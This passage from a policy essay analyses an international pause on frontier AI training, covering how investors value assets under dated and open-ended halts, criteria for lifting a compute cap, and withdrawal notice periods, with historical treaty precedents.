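Most supporters' main reply is that safety research during the pause would make the restart safer. In Gan's model of a US-Chinese agreement, a one-year pause with continued safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 27%. A two-year pause lowers it to 7% if the danger ends once the first country reaches its goal, but leaves it at 79% if the other country's programme remains dangerous until it finishes too. Nobody has measured how much a year of safety research reduces the danger, so these figures mainly show how strongly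 the estimated risk depends on the model's assumptions.

Some of the missing evidence could be collected during a pause. Researchers could train a small, permitted model every six months to measure how fast methods were improving, and inspectors who tracked new chips would know how many had accumulated. It would be harder to learn whether safety methods that work on existing models also work on stronger ones, because nobody could train them. A staged restart could test this. Governments could reasonably move faster if safety methods kept working after each increase, and would have good reason to slow down if large increases produced more serious surprises than small ones.

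### How the expected end affects the beginning

As soon as a pause starts, investors have to guess how it will end. For example, an investor who discounts future money at 10% a year might own a half-built data centre designed for frontier training. It would be worth $100 million when training resumes, cost $10 million a year to keep, and sell for $40 million today.

| What the owner expects | Value of waiting | Better choice |
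|---|---|---|
| Full resumption after exactly two years | $64 million | Keep it |
| No end date, but a 50% chance each year of full resumption | $65 million | Keep it |
| No end date, and a 20% chance each year of full resumption | $30 million | Sell |
| Full resumption after exactly five years | $20 million | Sell |
| Resumption after two years under a ceiling that halves the site's value | $22 million | Sell |

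An open-ended halt is therefore not always more expensive than a dated one. With a 50% chance of ending each year, it lasts two years on average, and the owner makes the same choice as under a dated halt of that length. But one speech by a president could reduce that chance to 20% and make the owner sell in the first month. Lenders may also prefer a dated halt, since loans have to be repaid by a set date. If this reasoning is right, McCluskey's finding that a pause's length hardly affects share prices looks doubtful.

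Announcing an end date for a pause helps only if investors believe it. Matthew Barnett pointed out in the 2023 debate that some temporary bans, such as the one on above-ground nuclear tests, had become permanent. Pauses can also end early, as Dublin's halt on grid connections did.

These expectations also affect how much delayed progress arrives when a pause ends. Investors who expect a short halt and full resumption keep building, which lowers the initial economic cost but makes the restart more abrupt. If they expect a long halt, they abandon more projects, which raises the immediate economic cost but leaves fewer chips ready for use when the halt ends.

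A known end date also gives everyone time to prepare. The limits on battleship construction that began with the Washington Naval Treaty expired at the end of 1936, and Britain started building two new battleships on 1 January 1937.

### Deciding when to lift the halt

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examines how an agreement to cap training computation might end. None of the eight arms-control and environmental regimes Finke reviewed specified an achievement that would end the regime. Most of their exit clauses deal with countries that want to leave before the goal has been reached. Finke then graded possible reasons for relaxing an AI agreement on criteria including how accurately each would reflect the real danger and how easily the parties could verify it.

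| Reason to relax the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed period has passed | Low | High | Developers can prepare for the date |
| AI has caused no serious incidents | Medium | High | Opponents of relaxation could stage incidents |
| A joint global AI project exists | Medium | High | Countries may not want to create such a powerful body |
| Safety research and society are ready | High | Medium | Experts disagree about what is enough |

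A medium grade for an absence of incidents seems generous, since years without accidents from existing models would be weak evidence about much stronger ones. The parties really want to know about readiness, but it is hard to test. Finke describes one attempt, in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get a protected model to answer ten harmful questions. None obtained answers to all ten. When the developers opened a later test to the public, several people succeeded within five days. If the parties to a treaty had relied on the first result, they might have relaxed its limits too early.

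Scher and colleagues suggest demanding conditions for ending a pause: years of demonstrated success in AI safety research, expert consensus that the methods will work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious, internationally monitored project. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* warns that very high standards can keep a pause going too long, because people continue to die of other causes and civilisation faces other dangers in the meantime. By its rough estimate, another year of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on which of those losses one counts. The principle is sensible, but applying it requires an estimate of how fast the risk is falling.

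Finke would postpone the decision. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. These would take effect only if the parties accepted them. If they did not, they could agree to extend the pause by two years or end it. The proposal seems to imply that the agreement lapses if they agree on nothing, so a government that wants to resume could reject every proposal and wait. If the agreement continued instead, a government that benefits from the pause could block its end. Finke suggests letting a chosen group of parties decide, which would reduce deadlock, but the United States and China would probably both insist on being in the group.

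### Leaving early

Finke would let a country withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke mainly has in mind a country outside the agreement suddenly acquiring enough chips for frontier training. Four months is roughly how long the fastest large data centre took to build, so members could leave in time to stay ahead. If no outsider could develop frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

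Stored-up progress makes the notice period more important. A training halt leaves the largest data centres running, so a country that withdrew could finish a frontier run within weeks. The other parties would have to do most of their preparation during the notice period. A much longer period would give them more time but might tempt a worried government to cheat rather than wait.

Countries can also exploit the rules on notice. North Korea announced in 1993 that it would leave the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, then suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. When it left in 2003, it argued that it needed to give only one more day's notice. Many governments still do not recognise its withdrawal.

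If a party leaves the pause early, the others could resume their own training, although they may not want to. In a version of Gan's model where an immediate race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, the leading country would rather keep waiting than race. Its threat to resume becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous.
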